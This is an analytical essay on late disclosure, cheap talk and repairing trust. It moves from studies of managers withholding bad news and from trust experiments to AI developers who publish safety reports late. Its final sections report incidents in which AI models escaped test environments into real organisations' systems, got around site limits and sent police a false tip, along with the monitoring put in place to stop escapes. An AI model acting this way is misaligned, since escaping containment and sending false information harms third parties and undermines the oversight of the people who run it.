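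Because the notice includes a reason, the fall in price reflects reactions to both the delay and the explanation. The shares also kept drifting down over the following year, so the initial reaction was incomplete. An older study by Alford and others, which Bartov and Konchitchki discuss, found no significant fall between the deadline and the eventual filing of annual accounts unless the company was more than 17 days late. Bartov and Konchitchki suspect that errors in a commercial database caused some companies in that study to be classified as late when they had filed on time.

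### Why good news is sometimes late

If investors value companies less when they report late, a company with good news has a reason to report promptly. Kim and colleagues tested Brett Trueman's 1990 theory that some good news comes late because managers are still manipulating the figures to look better. The manipulation may take time, or managers may wait to see what competitors report before deciding how much profit to show.

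A company's tax expense is one of the last items its accountants settle, so it gives managers a last chance to raise profits. Kim and colleagues found that companies that reported good news late were more likely to have lowered their estimated tax rate in the final quarter than companies that reported good news early or bad news late. They found no such link for methods of raising profits that managers can use only before the year ends. This pattern would be expected if companies reported late because they were still working on their accounts after the year ended.

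Investors discounted late reports even when the earnings surprise was the same. Kim and colleagues traced the discount to companies that needed a lower tax expense to beat analysts' forecasts, so investors who can examine the tax line have less need to judge a company by when it reports. UCLA Anderson Review reports that shares in companies whose late good news was linked to tax management did 1% worse over two days than shares in other companies with late good news.

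Difficult audits could instead explain the link between lateness and manipulation. Kim and colleagues still find the link when they allow for mergers, unusual items and staff turnover, and when they leave out companies with weak internal controls. It also grew stronger after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which made manipulation harder and so perhaps slower. However, they do not claim that manipulation caused the delays.

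### Bad news with no due date

Most news has no expected date, so outsiders can't see that it is late, and researchers have to infer the delay. Kothari, Shu and Wysocki (2009), in *Do Managers Withhold Bad News?*, inferred it from the size of price movements. Suppose one company has news that will raise its share price by 10 and another has news that will lower it by 10. If the good news leaks, the price might rise by 6 before the announcement and by only 4 on the day. If managers keep the bad news secret, the price falls by the full 10 on the day.

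Kothari and colleagues found larger reactions to bad news than to good, and concluded that managers on average delay bad news. They studied dividend changes and managers' earnings forecasts, according to NYCU's *The Effect of News*, a review of the paper. The review adds that the difference shrank after Regulation Fair Disclosure, a US rule against telling favoured investors first. That fits the idea that good news had been leaking.

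According to the review, the method depends on share prices reflecting information accurately. With forecasts, the difference may also arise because investors believe a manager's bad news more readily than good news, since the manager has less reason to invent it. Similarly, receivers in Charness's experiment nearly always believed senders who admitted to the less attractive choice. This explanation applies less to dividend cuts, which are actions rather than claims. In either case, investors react to the content of the news, because they can't react to a delay they don't know about.

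*Do managers disclose or withhold bad news?* (2019) describes the earlier evidence as conflicting. Some managers have a reason to disclose bad news early, since shareholders may sue a company that withheld it. Outsiders can't observe what managers know, so the study uses unusually high short selling (bets that the share price will fall) as a sign of bad news. Companies with more of these bets disclosed less bad news. This tendency was weaker where the risk of lawsuits was higher and stronger where managers had more reason to support the share price. Deliberate withholding would explain both differences, although short sellers may also seek out companies that disclose little.

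Managers of failing companies may have less to fear from being caught withholding news, because they expect to lose their jobs anyway. *The Pros and Cons of Disclosing News in Distressed Organizations* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2022) reports that managers issue fewer earnings forecasts as financial distress deepens, and presents this as a possible sign of withholding. But earnings are also harder to forecast when a company is close to failure.

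*How often do managers withhold information?*, by Bertomeu, Ma and Marinovic, fits a model of voluntary disclosure to managers' annual earnings forecasts and estimates that most silent managers are not hiding anything. Its figures imply that, out of 100 managers, 35 face some obstacle to disclosure (such as having no information), about 11 withhold what they know, and 54 disclose it. About 11 of the 46 silent managers, or 24%, are therefore hiding something. This estimate depends on the model being right about why managers stay silent, since nobody observed what they knew.

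### Insiders who buy shares

Managers can make their claims more credible by buying shares in their own company. Suppose a manager buys 2,000 shares at $50 and then describes a promising strategy. If the shares are really worth $60, the manager gains $20,000. If they are worth $40, a manager who can't sell before investors find out loses $20,000. This possible loss makes the purchase a costly signal.

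Gu and Li (2007), in *The Credibility of Voluntary Disclosure and Insider Stock Transactions*, studied high-technology companies that chose to describe their plans for innovation. Such descriptions are subjective and hard to verify, which makes them close to cheap talk. Share prices still rose after these disclosures, and rose more if insiders had bought shares beforehand. The extra rise was larger for companies that outsiders knew less about, such as young companies and those followed by few analysts. Insider buying should matter most for these companies because investors have little other information about them.

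Higher returns also followed the purchases, so the insiders probably did have good news that investors hadn't fully allowed for. But these insiders bought before they spoke, and the disclosures weren't late. The study is evidence that an action can make unverifiable statements more credible, but it doesn't test whether a later action can restore belief in a late message.

Investors may also have responded to the purchases without believing the words any more than before. In *Insider Trading in Hong Kong*, Firth, Leung and Rui (2009) studied legal trading by company directors between 1993 and 1999. Directors' purchases appeared to signal that shares were underpriced, and their sales that shares were overpriced. An insider's purchase can therefore be informative by itself.

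*Insider Trading and Voluntary Disclosures* found that managers who planned to buy shares issued more bad-news forecasts beforehand, which lowered the price they had to pay. They bought less before these forecasts and more after them, and the pattern was stronger for chief executives than for other managers. An investor who sees a chief executive buy just after a gloomy forecast has some reason to think the shares are worth more than their price, and also to doubt the forecast.

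## Whether a record of good conduct repairs belief

A chief executive's share purchase is a single act, and investors can interpret it in more than one way. A sender who deals repeatedly with the same receivers also builds a record, which a sender who disclosed late might use to regain their belief. In the main models of this process, each message is cheap talk when it is sent, but the receiver later learns whether it was true.

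Sobel's *A Theory of Credibility* (1985) models a receiver who is unsure of the sender's motives. The sender can show that it is reliable only through its actions, and becomes credible by consistently giving accurate and valuable information. A sender with bad motives can do the same for a while and then exploit its reputation by lying.

### How much each accurate message proves

In the two-date example of release under scrutiny, the receiver's belief that the sender was good was 0.4 for a late sender and 0.8 for an early one who had passed the test. Suppose the late sender then sends more messages, which the receiver can check afterwards. A good sender always tells the truth, while a bad one does so only a fraction p of the time. Each accurate message therefore multiplies the odds that the sender is good by 1/p.

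| How often a bad sender tells the truth | Effect of an accurate message on the odds | Accurate messages needed to go from 0.4 to about 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | × 2 | 3 |
| 70% | × 1.43 | 5 |
| 90% | × 1.11 | 17 |
| 100% | × 1 | no number is enough |

A receiver needs a longer record to tell a bad sender from a good one when the bad sender imitates the good one closely, and it imitates most closely when it has little to gain from lying. Suppose a bad sender expects to send ten more messages, each worth 1 to it if believed, and that nobody will believe it again after a lie. It would lie for a gain of 20 but not for a gain of 3. A bad firm would therefore report accurately on its minor products, and a buyer would learn almost nothing from that record about whether to believe its report on the product that brings in most of its revenue.

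A lie has a likelihood ratio of zero in this example, because a good sender never tells one. After a lie, belief that the sender is good falls to zero, and no number of accurate messages can raise it again. Bils, Judd and Smith (2024) describe the typical pattern in such models as early trust-building followed by exploitation, which destroys trust from then on. In their own model, a known adversary may have a secret source of intelligence. She avoids acting on what she learns so that she seems ignorant, and her target then acts more openly. Eventually the intelligence becomes so valuable that she uses it, which reveals that she has the source.

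### When honest senders make mistakes

Belief in a sender can recover after a false message if honest senders sometimes send false messages too. *Using Privileged Information to Manipulate Markets* (Benabou and Laroque, 1992) extends Sobel's model to senders whose private information is sometimes wrong. The public then can't be sure whether a false announcement was a lie or a mistake, so a dishonest insider can manipulate share prices repeatedly without ever being fully found out.

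Suppose a good sender's information is right 90% of the time. A bad sender has equally good information but deliberately reverses a quarter of its messages, so it is right 70% of the time. A correct message multiplies the odds that the sender is good by 9/7, or about 1.29, and a wrong one divides them by three. If belief that a late sender is good starts at 0.4, a wrong message lowers it to 0.18. Five correct messages in a row then bring it back to 0.44, and it takes 12 to reach 0.8, compared with about seven without the mistake.

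Because even honest senders make mistakes, an error need not ruin a sender's credibility, and this protects dishonest senders as well as honest ones. Benabou and Laroque conclude that where the public can't easily verify whether insiders are truthful, restrictions on their trading may be needed to keep prices informative. A receiver may also have to judge the sender's competence. *The Confidence Game* (2026), which models how AI systems report their confidence, gives the sender two hidden qualities, honesty and ability, and a run of errors could point to a lack of either.

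How easily a sender can blame a false message on an honest mistake depends on what the message was about. A firm that wrongly predicted few breakdowns may have been unlucky, but a firm that said its March tests were clean when it had the bad results on file can hardly blame bad luck. The second case is closer to Sobel's model than to Benabou and Laroque's.

### What keeps a sender honest

A bad sender with a good record may eventually lie, but honesty can remain in the sender's interest if the relationship lasts. *Credibility of Voluntary Disclosure* (Stocken, 2000) studies a manager who tells an investor something the investor can't verify. If they meet only once, no communication takes place. If they meet repeatedly, the manager almost always tells the truth, as long as the manager is patient, the later accounts are a good enough check on the manager's claims, and the investor judges the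 record over a long enough period.

The length of the period matters because luck can hide exaggeration in a short record. Suppose an honest manager's forecasts turn out too high half the time, and an exaggerating manager's 70% of the time. An investor who stops trusting any manager with at least seven out of ten forecasts too high catches 65% of exaggerators, but also distrusts 17% of honest managers. If the investor instead waits for 100 forecasts and stops trusting managers with at least 60 too high, he catches about 99% of exaggerators and distrusts only 3% of honest managers. But a manager who makes one forecast a quarter needs 25 years to make 100.

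*A Reputation for Honesty* (2020) examines when a patient player is guaranteed a high payoff because others think it might be a type that never lies. The result requires others to believe that an honest type might make any of the possible announcements. If customers believed that an honest firm would never promise free repairs, for instance, the promise would show them that the firm was not honest, and keeping it could not build a reputation for honesty.

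Receivers can also control how much they risk while trust is low. In *Starting small to communicate* (Atakan, Koçkesen and Kubilay, 2020), the receiver's motives are in doubt. An adviser knows the right decision in each period and tells the receiver by cheap talk, but the receiver may secretly want a different one. If she ever acts on that bias, the adviser knows from then on that she is biased and tells her nothing more. Either the adviser or the receiver can choose how to divide a fixed total of stakes between the periods.

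Suppose there are three decisions. The right one is always 0 or 1, with equal probability, and a biased receiver wants a number 1 higher. The adviser starts out thinking that there is only a one-in-eight chance that she is unbiased. Atakan and colleagues' conditions then give this path, as long as she keeps making unbiased decisions:

| Decision | Share of the total stakes | Adviser's belief that she is unbiased |
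|---|---|---|
| First | 5% | 0.125 |
| Second | 19% | 0.25 |
| Third | 76% | 0.50 |

Each unbiased decision doubles the adviser's belief that the receiver is unbiased, and the stakes then quadruple. The first decision is informative even though it is small, because the second is not large enough to guarantee that a biased receiver behaves well. If almost everything depended on the third decision, a biased receiver would behave perfectly on the first two, and the adviser would learn nothing from her good conduct. A buyer who distrusts a late firm could also start with small orders and increase them, though this reverses the roles in the model.

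### Words and deeds in the laboratory

These models assume that receivers combine messages and conduct correctly. In *Words, Deeds, and Lies*, Duffy and Feltovich (2006) tested how people combine them. Each session had 20 participants, mostly students at the University of Pittsburgh, who played ten rounds of each of three games and met each partner only once per game. Before choosing, the receiver saw both a message about what the sender intended to do and what the sender had done in the previous round with someone else. In a second treatment, the receiver also saw the sender's previous message and could tell whether the sender had lied. Duffy and Feltovich ran six sessions of each treatment.

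The prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt work as described earlier, with one exception. In this stag hunt, a player who defects by hunting rabbits earns the same whatever the partner does, so nobody gains by misleading the partner. In Chicken, a player does best by making the opposite choice to the partner's, and would rather be the one who defects.

The table shows the share of cooperative choices. The first three columns come from the pair's earlier experiment (2002), in which receivers had at most one kind of information.

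| Game | Nothing | Message only | Previous action only | Message and previous action | Both, plus previous message |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 22% | 40% | 40% | 35% | 39% |
| Stag hunt | 61% | 84% | 76% | 78% | 82% |
| Chicken | 54% | 56% | 63% | 58% | 60% |

Duffy and Feltovich concluded in 2002 that messages are more effective than observed actions when the game makes messages credible, and less effective when it doesn't. Their data support the first claim better than the second. In the stag hunt, partners matched their choices 84% of the time with messages and 67% of the time with observed actions. But in the prisoner's dilemma, where a promise to cooperate should be worthless, messages worked as well as observed actions.

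Players who saw both a message and previous conduct did no better than those who saw only one, because the two often conflicted. In the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt, when the two signals agreed, results were about as good as with a single signal, or better. When they conflicted, results were much worse, close to those of players with no information. In Chicken, agreement between the signals made no significant difference to cooperation and only a modest difference to coordination.

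Duffy and Feltovich's counts also show how informative each signal was to a receiver. The next table gives likelihood ratios for the first treatment, in which receivers could not see the previous message. Each ratio compares how common the signal was among senders who then cooperated with how common it was among those who then defected.

| Game | "I will cooperate" | Cooperated in the previous round |
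|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1.4 | 2.8 |
| Stag hunt | 3.1 | 4.1 |
| Chicken | 2.5 | 1.9 |

One past action was therefore twice as informative as a promise in the prisoner's dilemma, but less informative in Chicken. A receiver can't multiply the two ratios, because senders who had just cooperated were more likely to promise to cooperate again.

It is less clear whether to trust a sender's message or their previous action when the two conflict. In Duffy and Feltovich's regressions, which allow for differences between individuals, the message was the better predictor in all three games. Senders who had just defected but now promised to cooperate were more likely to cooperate than senders who had just cooperated but now announced that they would defect. The raw counts for the prisoner's dilemma in the second treatment show the opposite, with 14% of the first group cooperating (21 of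 146) and 31% of the second (8 of 26).

### Admitting bad conduct

In the second treatment, receivers could distinguish a sender who had defected after promising to cooperate from one who had defected after saying so. This comparison is the closest in the experiment to a late sender's problem. In the prisoner's dilemma, the following senders all promised to cooperate in the current round:

| Previous round | Number of cases | Sender then cooperated | Receiver cooperated |
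|---|---|---|---|
| Promised to cooperate and did | 179 | 85% | 43% |
| Said they would defect and did | 53 | 26% | 43% |
| Promised to cooperate but defected | 93 | 8% | 17% |

Senders in the last two rows had all defected earlier and were now making the same promise, but those who had been open about defecting were more than three times as likely to keep it. About three in four of the open senders still broke the promise, yet receivers cooperated with them as often as with senders who had a clean record.

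Across all the data, a sender's previous message significantly improved predictions of what the sender would do, but Duffy and Feltovich could not confirm that receivers used it. They suggest that senders lie less when they know others can detect a lie, and that receivers then have less need to check. Messages in the prisoner's dilemma were truthful 64% of the time when the previous message was visible and 56% when it was not.

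Some senders exploited their good record. Among those who had promised to cooperate and done so in the previous round, cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma fell from about 85% to 70% in the final round, when a good reputation could no longer help them. In a model with only selfish players, it would have fallen to zero.

A sender's record in this experiment was a single round with a different partner. The results therefore concern how people read a record, and do not show whether a longer one could repair lost trust.

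### Language models as players

AI systems also interpret messages based on recent conduct. In *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026) had copies of four small open-weight language models play each other for ten rounds. The games were the prisoner's dilemma, the stag hunt, a version of Chicken, and one in which the players' interests aligned. In half of the 19,200 pairings, each player sent a one-sentence message before every round.

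The models switched between their two options in 63.8% of rounds without messages and 18.9% with them. With messages, they also cooperated more and earned more. But much of the 63.8% comes from two models, Qwen and Granite, which usually alternated throughout the game. Lorè and colleagues can't rule out that these models simply tended not to repeat their last answer.

In a follow-up, the researchers varied the partner's last action and the tone of its next message separately. After a cooperative action, a self-interested message made Gemma, another of the models, 12 percentage points more likely to switch than a message about mutual benefit did. After an uncooperative action, it made Gemma 24 points less likely to switch. Falcon and Granite also responded strongly to the combination of action and tone, and Qwen only slightly. This resembles the trouble that Duffy and Feltovich's receivers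 had with conflicting signals. But switching measures how stable a model's play is, and a model that defects in every round counts as perfectly stable, so these results don't measure whether a model believes its partner.

*Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (2026) looked more directly at memory of past conduct, in a game where AI agents share a natural environment and can attack each other. Giving the agents a memory of one another's reputations raised the surviving share of the environment from 40% to 54% when they could not lie about their plans, and from 46% to 61% when they could. But the memory hardly changed the number of attacks, and permitting lies also helped the environment, so the benefit didn't depend on agents becoming more truthful or peaceful.

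### Trust after a broken promise

*Promises and lies* (Schweitzer, Hershey and Bradlow, 2006) reports the most direct test of repair. Each of 262 participants played seven rounds with what they thought was the same anonymous partner. In every round, the participant had $6 to keep or pass on. Passing tripled it to $18, and the partner decided how much to return. The researchers scripted the partner, who returned nothing in the first two rounds and $9 in each of the other five. Participants learned what the partner had chosen even in rounds when they kept their money.

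Before each of the first two rounds, half of the participants also received a false promise that the partner would return $12, and the other half received no message. Before the third round, the partner promised to return $9 from then on, apologized, did both or did neither. This gave eight groups, and the partner's conduct was the same in all of them.

Among participants who received no message before the third round, those who had received false promises were no less trusting in that round than the others. Both groups had just lost faith in the partner. Once the partner began to behave well, the share who passed their money was lower among deceived participants than among the others, by 15 percentage points in the fourth round, 30 in the fifth and 36 in the sixth. Good conduct restored trust in a partner who had been selfish without lying, but did much less to restore it in one who had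 lied.

Schweitzer and colleagues fitted a curve to the rounds of good conduct to estimate where trust would settle if the partner went on behaving well. Their estimates of long-run earnings imply these shares of participants passing their money:

| Message before the third round | No earlier lies | Earlier lies |
|---|---|---|
| None | 89% | 52% |
| Promise | 90% | 60% |
| Apology | 92% | 58% |
| Promise and apology | 86% | 73% |

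The 37-point gap in the first row is statistically significant, but the estimate is imprecise. The claim that trust "never fully recovers" after deception also relies on extending the curve beyond the four observed rounds of recovery. A longer run of good conduct might have closed more of the gap than the curve predicts.

A promise mostly affected how quickly trust recovered. Among participants who had not been deceived, it raised the share who passed in the third round by 58 percentage points. By the sixth round, good conduct had restored trust without a promise, and the promise no longer made a detectable difference. After earlier lies, the promise added only about 7 percentage points in the third round. The apology had no significant effect in either case, perhaps because it gave no explanation and offered no compensation.

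Lying was profitable at first. A lying partner would have earned an average of $12.10 a round across the four kinds of message in the first two rounds, compared with $8.53 for a partner who was merely selfish. Over the next four rounds, the liar would have earned $3.95 a round and the selfish partner $6.48. The liar would therefore have been about $3 behind after six rounds, and would have done better only if the relationship had ended sooner, as in Sobel's account of when to exploit trust. Participants passed their money less often once they knew that a round was the last, so they seemed to expect something similar.

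The lie may not explain the whole gap, because some of the later distrust may have come from losing money. False promises made participants 35 percentage points more likely to pass their money in the second round, so more of the deceived participants lost it. Schweitzer and colleagues did not vary the losses independently. They note that participants who trusted the partner early on, and so lost money, recovered their trust faster, but those participants may have been more trusting to begin with.

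### What this implies for a late report

Nobody in the trust experiment delayed a disclosure, so applying its results to late reports is an inference. Selfish partners who sent no message resemble a firm that had bad results in March and said nothing until July. Partners who sent false promises resemble a firm that had the same results but told buyers in May that its tests had found no problems. On this reading, later good conduct could restore most of the trust in the first firm but not in the second. A firm that said in March that it would report in July, and did, has kept a promise.

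Silence about bad results is still worse than what the silent partners did, because they hid nothing and participants saw each selfish choice within minutes. A firm that stays silent for four months leaves buyers with a false impression, and buyers who had reason to expect prompt news may feel deceived. The harm from such a silence is probably between the experiment's two cases, and closer to deception if the firm actively hid the results or answered questions evasively.

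Real buyers also see less of a firm's later conduct than these participants saw. Schweitzer and colleagues point out that their design favoured recovery, because people who have been let down often end the relationship and never find out whether the other side has improved. A firm that publishes one safety report a year also adds to its record slowly. If each accurate report multiplies the odds by 1.43, as in the earlier example, belief takes five years to rise from 0.4 to 0.8.

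Punctual reports of bad results would speed this up. Firms of every kind have reason to publish good results promptly, so a punctual report of good results does little to show that a firm no longer holds back bad news, while a punctual report of bad results shows much more. Suppose that firms which don't hold back bad news publish bad results on time in 90% of cases, allowing for honest delays, and that other firms do so in 30%. Each punctual report of bad results then triples the odds that the firm doesn't hold back bad news, and two would raise a buyer's belief that it doesn't from 0.4 to 0.86.

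## AI developers that publish safety findings late

Reporting bad results on time counts in a firm's favour only if readers know when the report was due. Custom and voluntary promises have mostly set the due dates for AI developers, although several laws now set them too. Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers publish safety reports on their models' abilities, test results and dangers. A system card or model card covers one model. Anthropic also publishes a risk report on its models in general every three to six months, and separate incident reports.

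Readers of safety findings include customers choosing a model, regulators and investors. They want to know whether the model is safe and whether its developer is careful, meaning that it tests thoroughly and acts on what it finds. Nobody has measured how often careful and careless AI developers publish late, so the conclusions about them here are inferred from game theory, and the percentages for each type are only illustrations.

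### What kind of message a safety report is

Outsiders can check only some of the statements in a safety report. If a developer publishes a score on a public test and sells access to the model, anyone can repeat the test. The score is close to hard evidence, because the developer can leave it out but would risk exposure by inventing it. The statement "We tested the model before release" describes something that nobody outside the company saw. Unless someone can inspect the company's records, it is cheap talk about a past act and open to Aumann's objection. "The risk is low" is a judgement, and even a reader with all the records might disagree with it.

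California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, prohibits developers of the most powerful AI models from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. Only companies with annual revenue above $500 million can be fined, and the maximum is $1 million per violation, so one fine is less than 0.2% of a year's revenue. On Kartik's scale of lying costs, these statements fall between cheap talk and hard evidence, but closer to cheap talk unless a lie would also bring lawsuits or drive customers away.

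An outside reviewer can check what the public can't, but how much the review is worth as evidence depends on its terms. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed part of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) explain in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part of their review. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. A review on these terms is hard evidence because the developer can suppress it but can't write it. If the developer does suppress a review, readers who don't know it took place can't infer anything from its absence.

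METR had different terms for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), another study of Anthropic, on how far AI is speeding up the company's own research. The reviewers could disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether their findings depended on the redacted material. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Because readers know that this evidence exists, a developer with bad news can't be mistaken for one with no news, as it could in Dye's model, but it can still be mistaken for one with an honest reason for secrecy.

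### Models released before their reports

Google launched Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 and described it as its most capable model yet. Nolan and Kahn (2025) reported on 9 April, in *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, that the model still had no model card. Google had promised at the White House in July 2023 to publish a safety report for every major public release that went beyond the state of the art, and made similar promises at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. A spokesperson said on 2 April that Google had tested the model before releasing it and that the documentation was "forthcoming".

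Google published the model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro about three weeks after the launch. The card was six pages long (Kahn and Nolan, 2025, *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*). Google denied that it had broken its promises. It called the release a "preview" and said it would publish a more detailed technical report once per model family, with the final version.

All three kinds of delay occurred here. Google released the model three weeks before it published the model card, so anyone who started using the model in that time had to make that decision without the card. Google also says it tested the model before the launch, so it had held at least some results for more than three weeks.

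Kevin Bankston, an adviser at the Center for Democracy and Technology, suggested that Google might not have finished its safety tests, or might have finished them and adopted a policy of withholding results until the model was available to everyone. The spokesperson's statement contradicts the first explanation. But Google would have wanted people to believe the statement whether or not it was true, so it is weak evidence.

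Unfinished tests are a poor excuse for a late safety report when the developer controls its own release date. Unlike the honest senders who disclose late in Gratton and colleagues' model, the developer can postpone the launch. If it launches anyway, the unfinished tests explain the late report but raise doubts about the release.

The card could have repaired some of the damage if it had included detailed results from attempts to make the model give dangerous answers, such as instructions for a biological weapon. Publishing those details would have hurt a developer with bad results more than one with good results. According to Bankston, the card lacked them. Either developer could have published six general pages without much harm to itself.

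OpenAI released Deep Research, a tool that does research online, early in 2025 and published its system card weeks later. The delay is again counted from the release, and early users had to decide whether to use the tool before they could read the card. Nolan and Kahn give no reason for the delay.

OpenAI published no technical safety report for GPT-4.1, which it released in April 2025. It said GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model" because the company's reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini, did better on many benchmarks, a comparison outsiders could check. But OpenAI also promoted GPT-4.1 as more capable than GPT-4o, an older model that had received a safety evaluation, so GPT-4o's results couldn't show that GPT-4.1 was equally safe. OpenAI released o3 and o4-mini the same week with a safety report, which suggests it could have produced one for GPT-4.1 too.

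Whether this silence is a bad sign depends on when OpenAI chose its rule. Suppose a developer decides before any testing that 30% of its models don't need a report. Good and bad models are then equally likely to go without one, so a missing report isn't evidence either way. Now suppose the developer also drops the report for half of the remaining models that test badly. Then 65% of bad models and 30% of good ones have no report, and a missing report lowers the probability that a model is good from 50% to about 32%. A dated, published rule would let readers tell these cases apart. The same question applies to Google's "once per model family" rule.

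Neither the White House nor the Seoul commitments set a publication date, so a developer could publish late without clearly breaking its commitment. The Seoul commitments also allowed a company to withhold information that would increase risk or reveal disproportionately sensitive commercial details. Some companies will have good reasons to use that exception, but careless companies can also claim it.

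### A report without a general release

Anthropic reversed the usual order with Claude Mythos Preview. It published the model's *System Card* (2026) on 7 April 2026 but did not offer the model to the general public, citing its hacking ability. It gave access to selected organisations that could use the model to secure their software. The public therefore had the card before it had to decide whether to use the model.

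Publishing promptly makes small errors more likely. On 8 April 2026, Anthropic corrected a document it had published the day before, removing a quotation attributed to the wrong model and revising its account of an outside organisation's findings. It had also published its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) on 7 April, and three days later it clarified that its testers had attacked one key component of its monitoring system, not the whole system. Both documents list the changes with their dates, so readers can see what the company first claimed.

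The security reason for holding back a model is plausible. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) models the release as a game in which a developer chooses when to give its new model to defenders, who repair software, and to attackers. A defender has to find a flaw, write, test and ship a patch, and then wait for people to install it. An attacker only has to find the flaw and write a working exploit, or derive one from a patch that has already shipped.

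A simplified version shows why a head start matters. Suppose each attempt at a step takes one round and succeeds a quarter of the time, except that shipping a tested patch always succeeds. On average, the defender then needs 13 rounds to ship a patch, and the attacker needs eight to have an exploit ready. If both sides get a better model that doubles their success rate, these times fall to seven rounds and four, so the attacker is still first. If only the defender gets the better model, the defender finishes first on average, in seven rounds to the attacker's eight.

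Landolt and colleagues find that early access for defenders is best for defenders and the developer across the range of abilities they consider. They estimated those abilities using a panel of language models, so the result is less well supported than the reasoning behind it. There is also some practical evidence that a head start helps. They note that Mozilla used Mythos Preview to find and fix 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox before the model's public release.

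The delay can also signal how much Anthropic cares about defenders. *The Oracle's Gambit* defines the developer's payoff as the defenders' welfare minus the income the developer loses by waiting. A developer that cared nothing for the defenders would release at once, so waiting is a greater net loss for it than for a careful developer. This difference meets the condition for separating good senders from bad ones, provided that limited access brings no other advantage. But a developer might also limit access to gain publicity or because it lacks the computing capacity to serve everyone.

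Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has cited the delay of Mythos in the company's defence. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, agrees that this and the other actions on Amodei's list came at substantial cost. Amodei acknowledges that a critic could find an ulterior motive for each of them. The cost is not in much dispute, but the evidence doesn't show that the same actions would have cost a careless developer more.

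Security can justify delaying the publication of a finding as well as the release of a model. On 5 December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI issued a joint statement about weaknesses that their models had found in cryptography. They had told the US government and restricted access to the findings, and said that the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public. The delay in telling the public began when the companies learned of the weaknesses. A careful developer would have good reason to delay, because publishing a weakness before anyone has repaired it helps attackers.

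A developer that cites security as its reason for publishing a safety finding late gains little credibility from that excuse alone, because a careless developer could say the same. A confidential report to an official is more useful, because it leaves a dated record that someone outside the company can later confirm. The security reason is also easier to believe when the delay has an end date. The software industry has a convention for this, in which the finder of a flaw usually gives the vendor 90 days to fix it, sometimes with 30 more, before publishing.

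### Incidents that came to light months later

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of a test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Two days later, Anthropic began searching the records of its own hacking tests. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that a review of 141,006 test runs found three incidents in which Claude models had gained access to the systems of real organisations. Anthropic had told the models they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected.

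Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) added a fourth incident, which the first search had missed. Then in October, the company's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described less serious cases, such as models submitting real forms or getting around a fee for public data. In one of these cases, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the police false information about an unsolved homicide, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia crime website* (2026).

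| Incident | Happened | Anthropic found it | Anthropic told the public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fourth hacking-test incident | January 2026 | August | 9 September |
| First three hacking-test incidents | April at the earliest | 24 July | 30 July |
| False tip to the police | 18 July | 28 September | 9 October |

Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* reports that the Philadelphia police called the "two-month delay in detecting and reporting" the tip unacceptable. Most of that delay was in detection, as the tip went unnoticed for 72 days. Anthropic then took nine days to tell the police and 11 to tell the public. If those dates are right, it could have withheld the news for at most 11 days.

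The discovery date ultimately comes from Anthropic, so it is cheap talk unless someone checks it against records. The date matters because a developer that found the tip in July and kept quiet until October would have concealed it for most of the 83 days.

Slow discovery also reflects badly on a developer. In models of hard evidence, the sender receives information by chance, but a developer decides how hard to look for incidents. Suppose a careful developer has a 50% chance each month of finding an undiscovered incident, and a careless one has a 10% chance. After two months, 25% of the careful developer's incidents would still be undiscovered, compared with 81% of the careless developer's. Learning that an incident went unnoticed for two months would then lower an observer's belief that the developer is careful from 50% to about 24%. This damages the developer's reputation for care as much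 as deliberate delay might damage its reputation for honesty.

*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the August report, notes that Anthropic disclosed another problem it had not noticed earlier, an eleven-month gap in a classifier, which is a program that screens a model's use for danger.

Anthropic's July disclosure followed OpenAI's so closely that it resembles the clustering in Acharya and colleagues' model, in which public news prompts managers to release what they already know. Anthropic says it learned where to look from OpenAI's news. The dates fit both explanations, and only internal records could show which is right. The two affected organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed the intrusions and might never have found out, which favours its explanation. A developer that wanted to hide the intrusions would have had a good chance of succeeding,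 though a smaller one after OpenAI's news had drawn attention to such incidents.

The fourth incident shows that a developer can have an honest reason to publish later, because a thorough search takes time. Anthropic wanted to disclose quickly, and its report of 30 July relied on an automated search that missed some relevant records. It found the January incident in August while collecting transcripts for METR, and then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A complete report might have taken until September. If readers penalize every late report, developers have a reason to publish before they finish searching.

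### Actions that outsiders cannot see

After each disclosure, Anthropic announced that it had changed its practices. It stopped all its hacking tests on 23 July, the day it found the first signs of a problem. In October it extended a ban on live internet access to all its internal evaluations. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a program that watches for models trying to escape a test environment, blocks the attempt and alerts a person.

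These measures may well be effective, but most readers can't observe them. When the company says it has cut off internet access, those readers get another message they can't verify, not an action that confirms an earlier message. An outside evaluator with access to the systems could check the claim and provide hard evidence.

Even if everyone could see the suspension, it might not separate careful developers from careless ones. Tests without live internet access are less realistic, so a developer that relies on its tests to decide whether a model is safe loses useful information, while one that treats them as a formality loses little. The suspension would then hurt the careful developer more, but a costly signal has to be harder for the careless developer to send. A pause that delayed the launch of a profitable model would be more persuasive, because a careless developer would be more tempted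 to launch without the tests.

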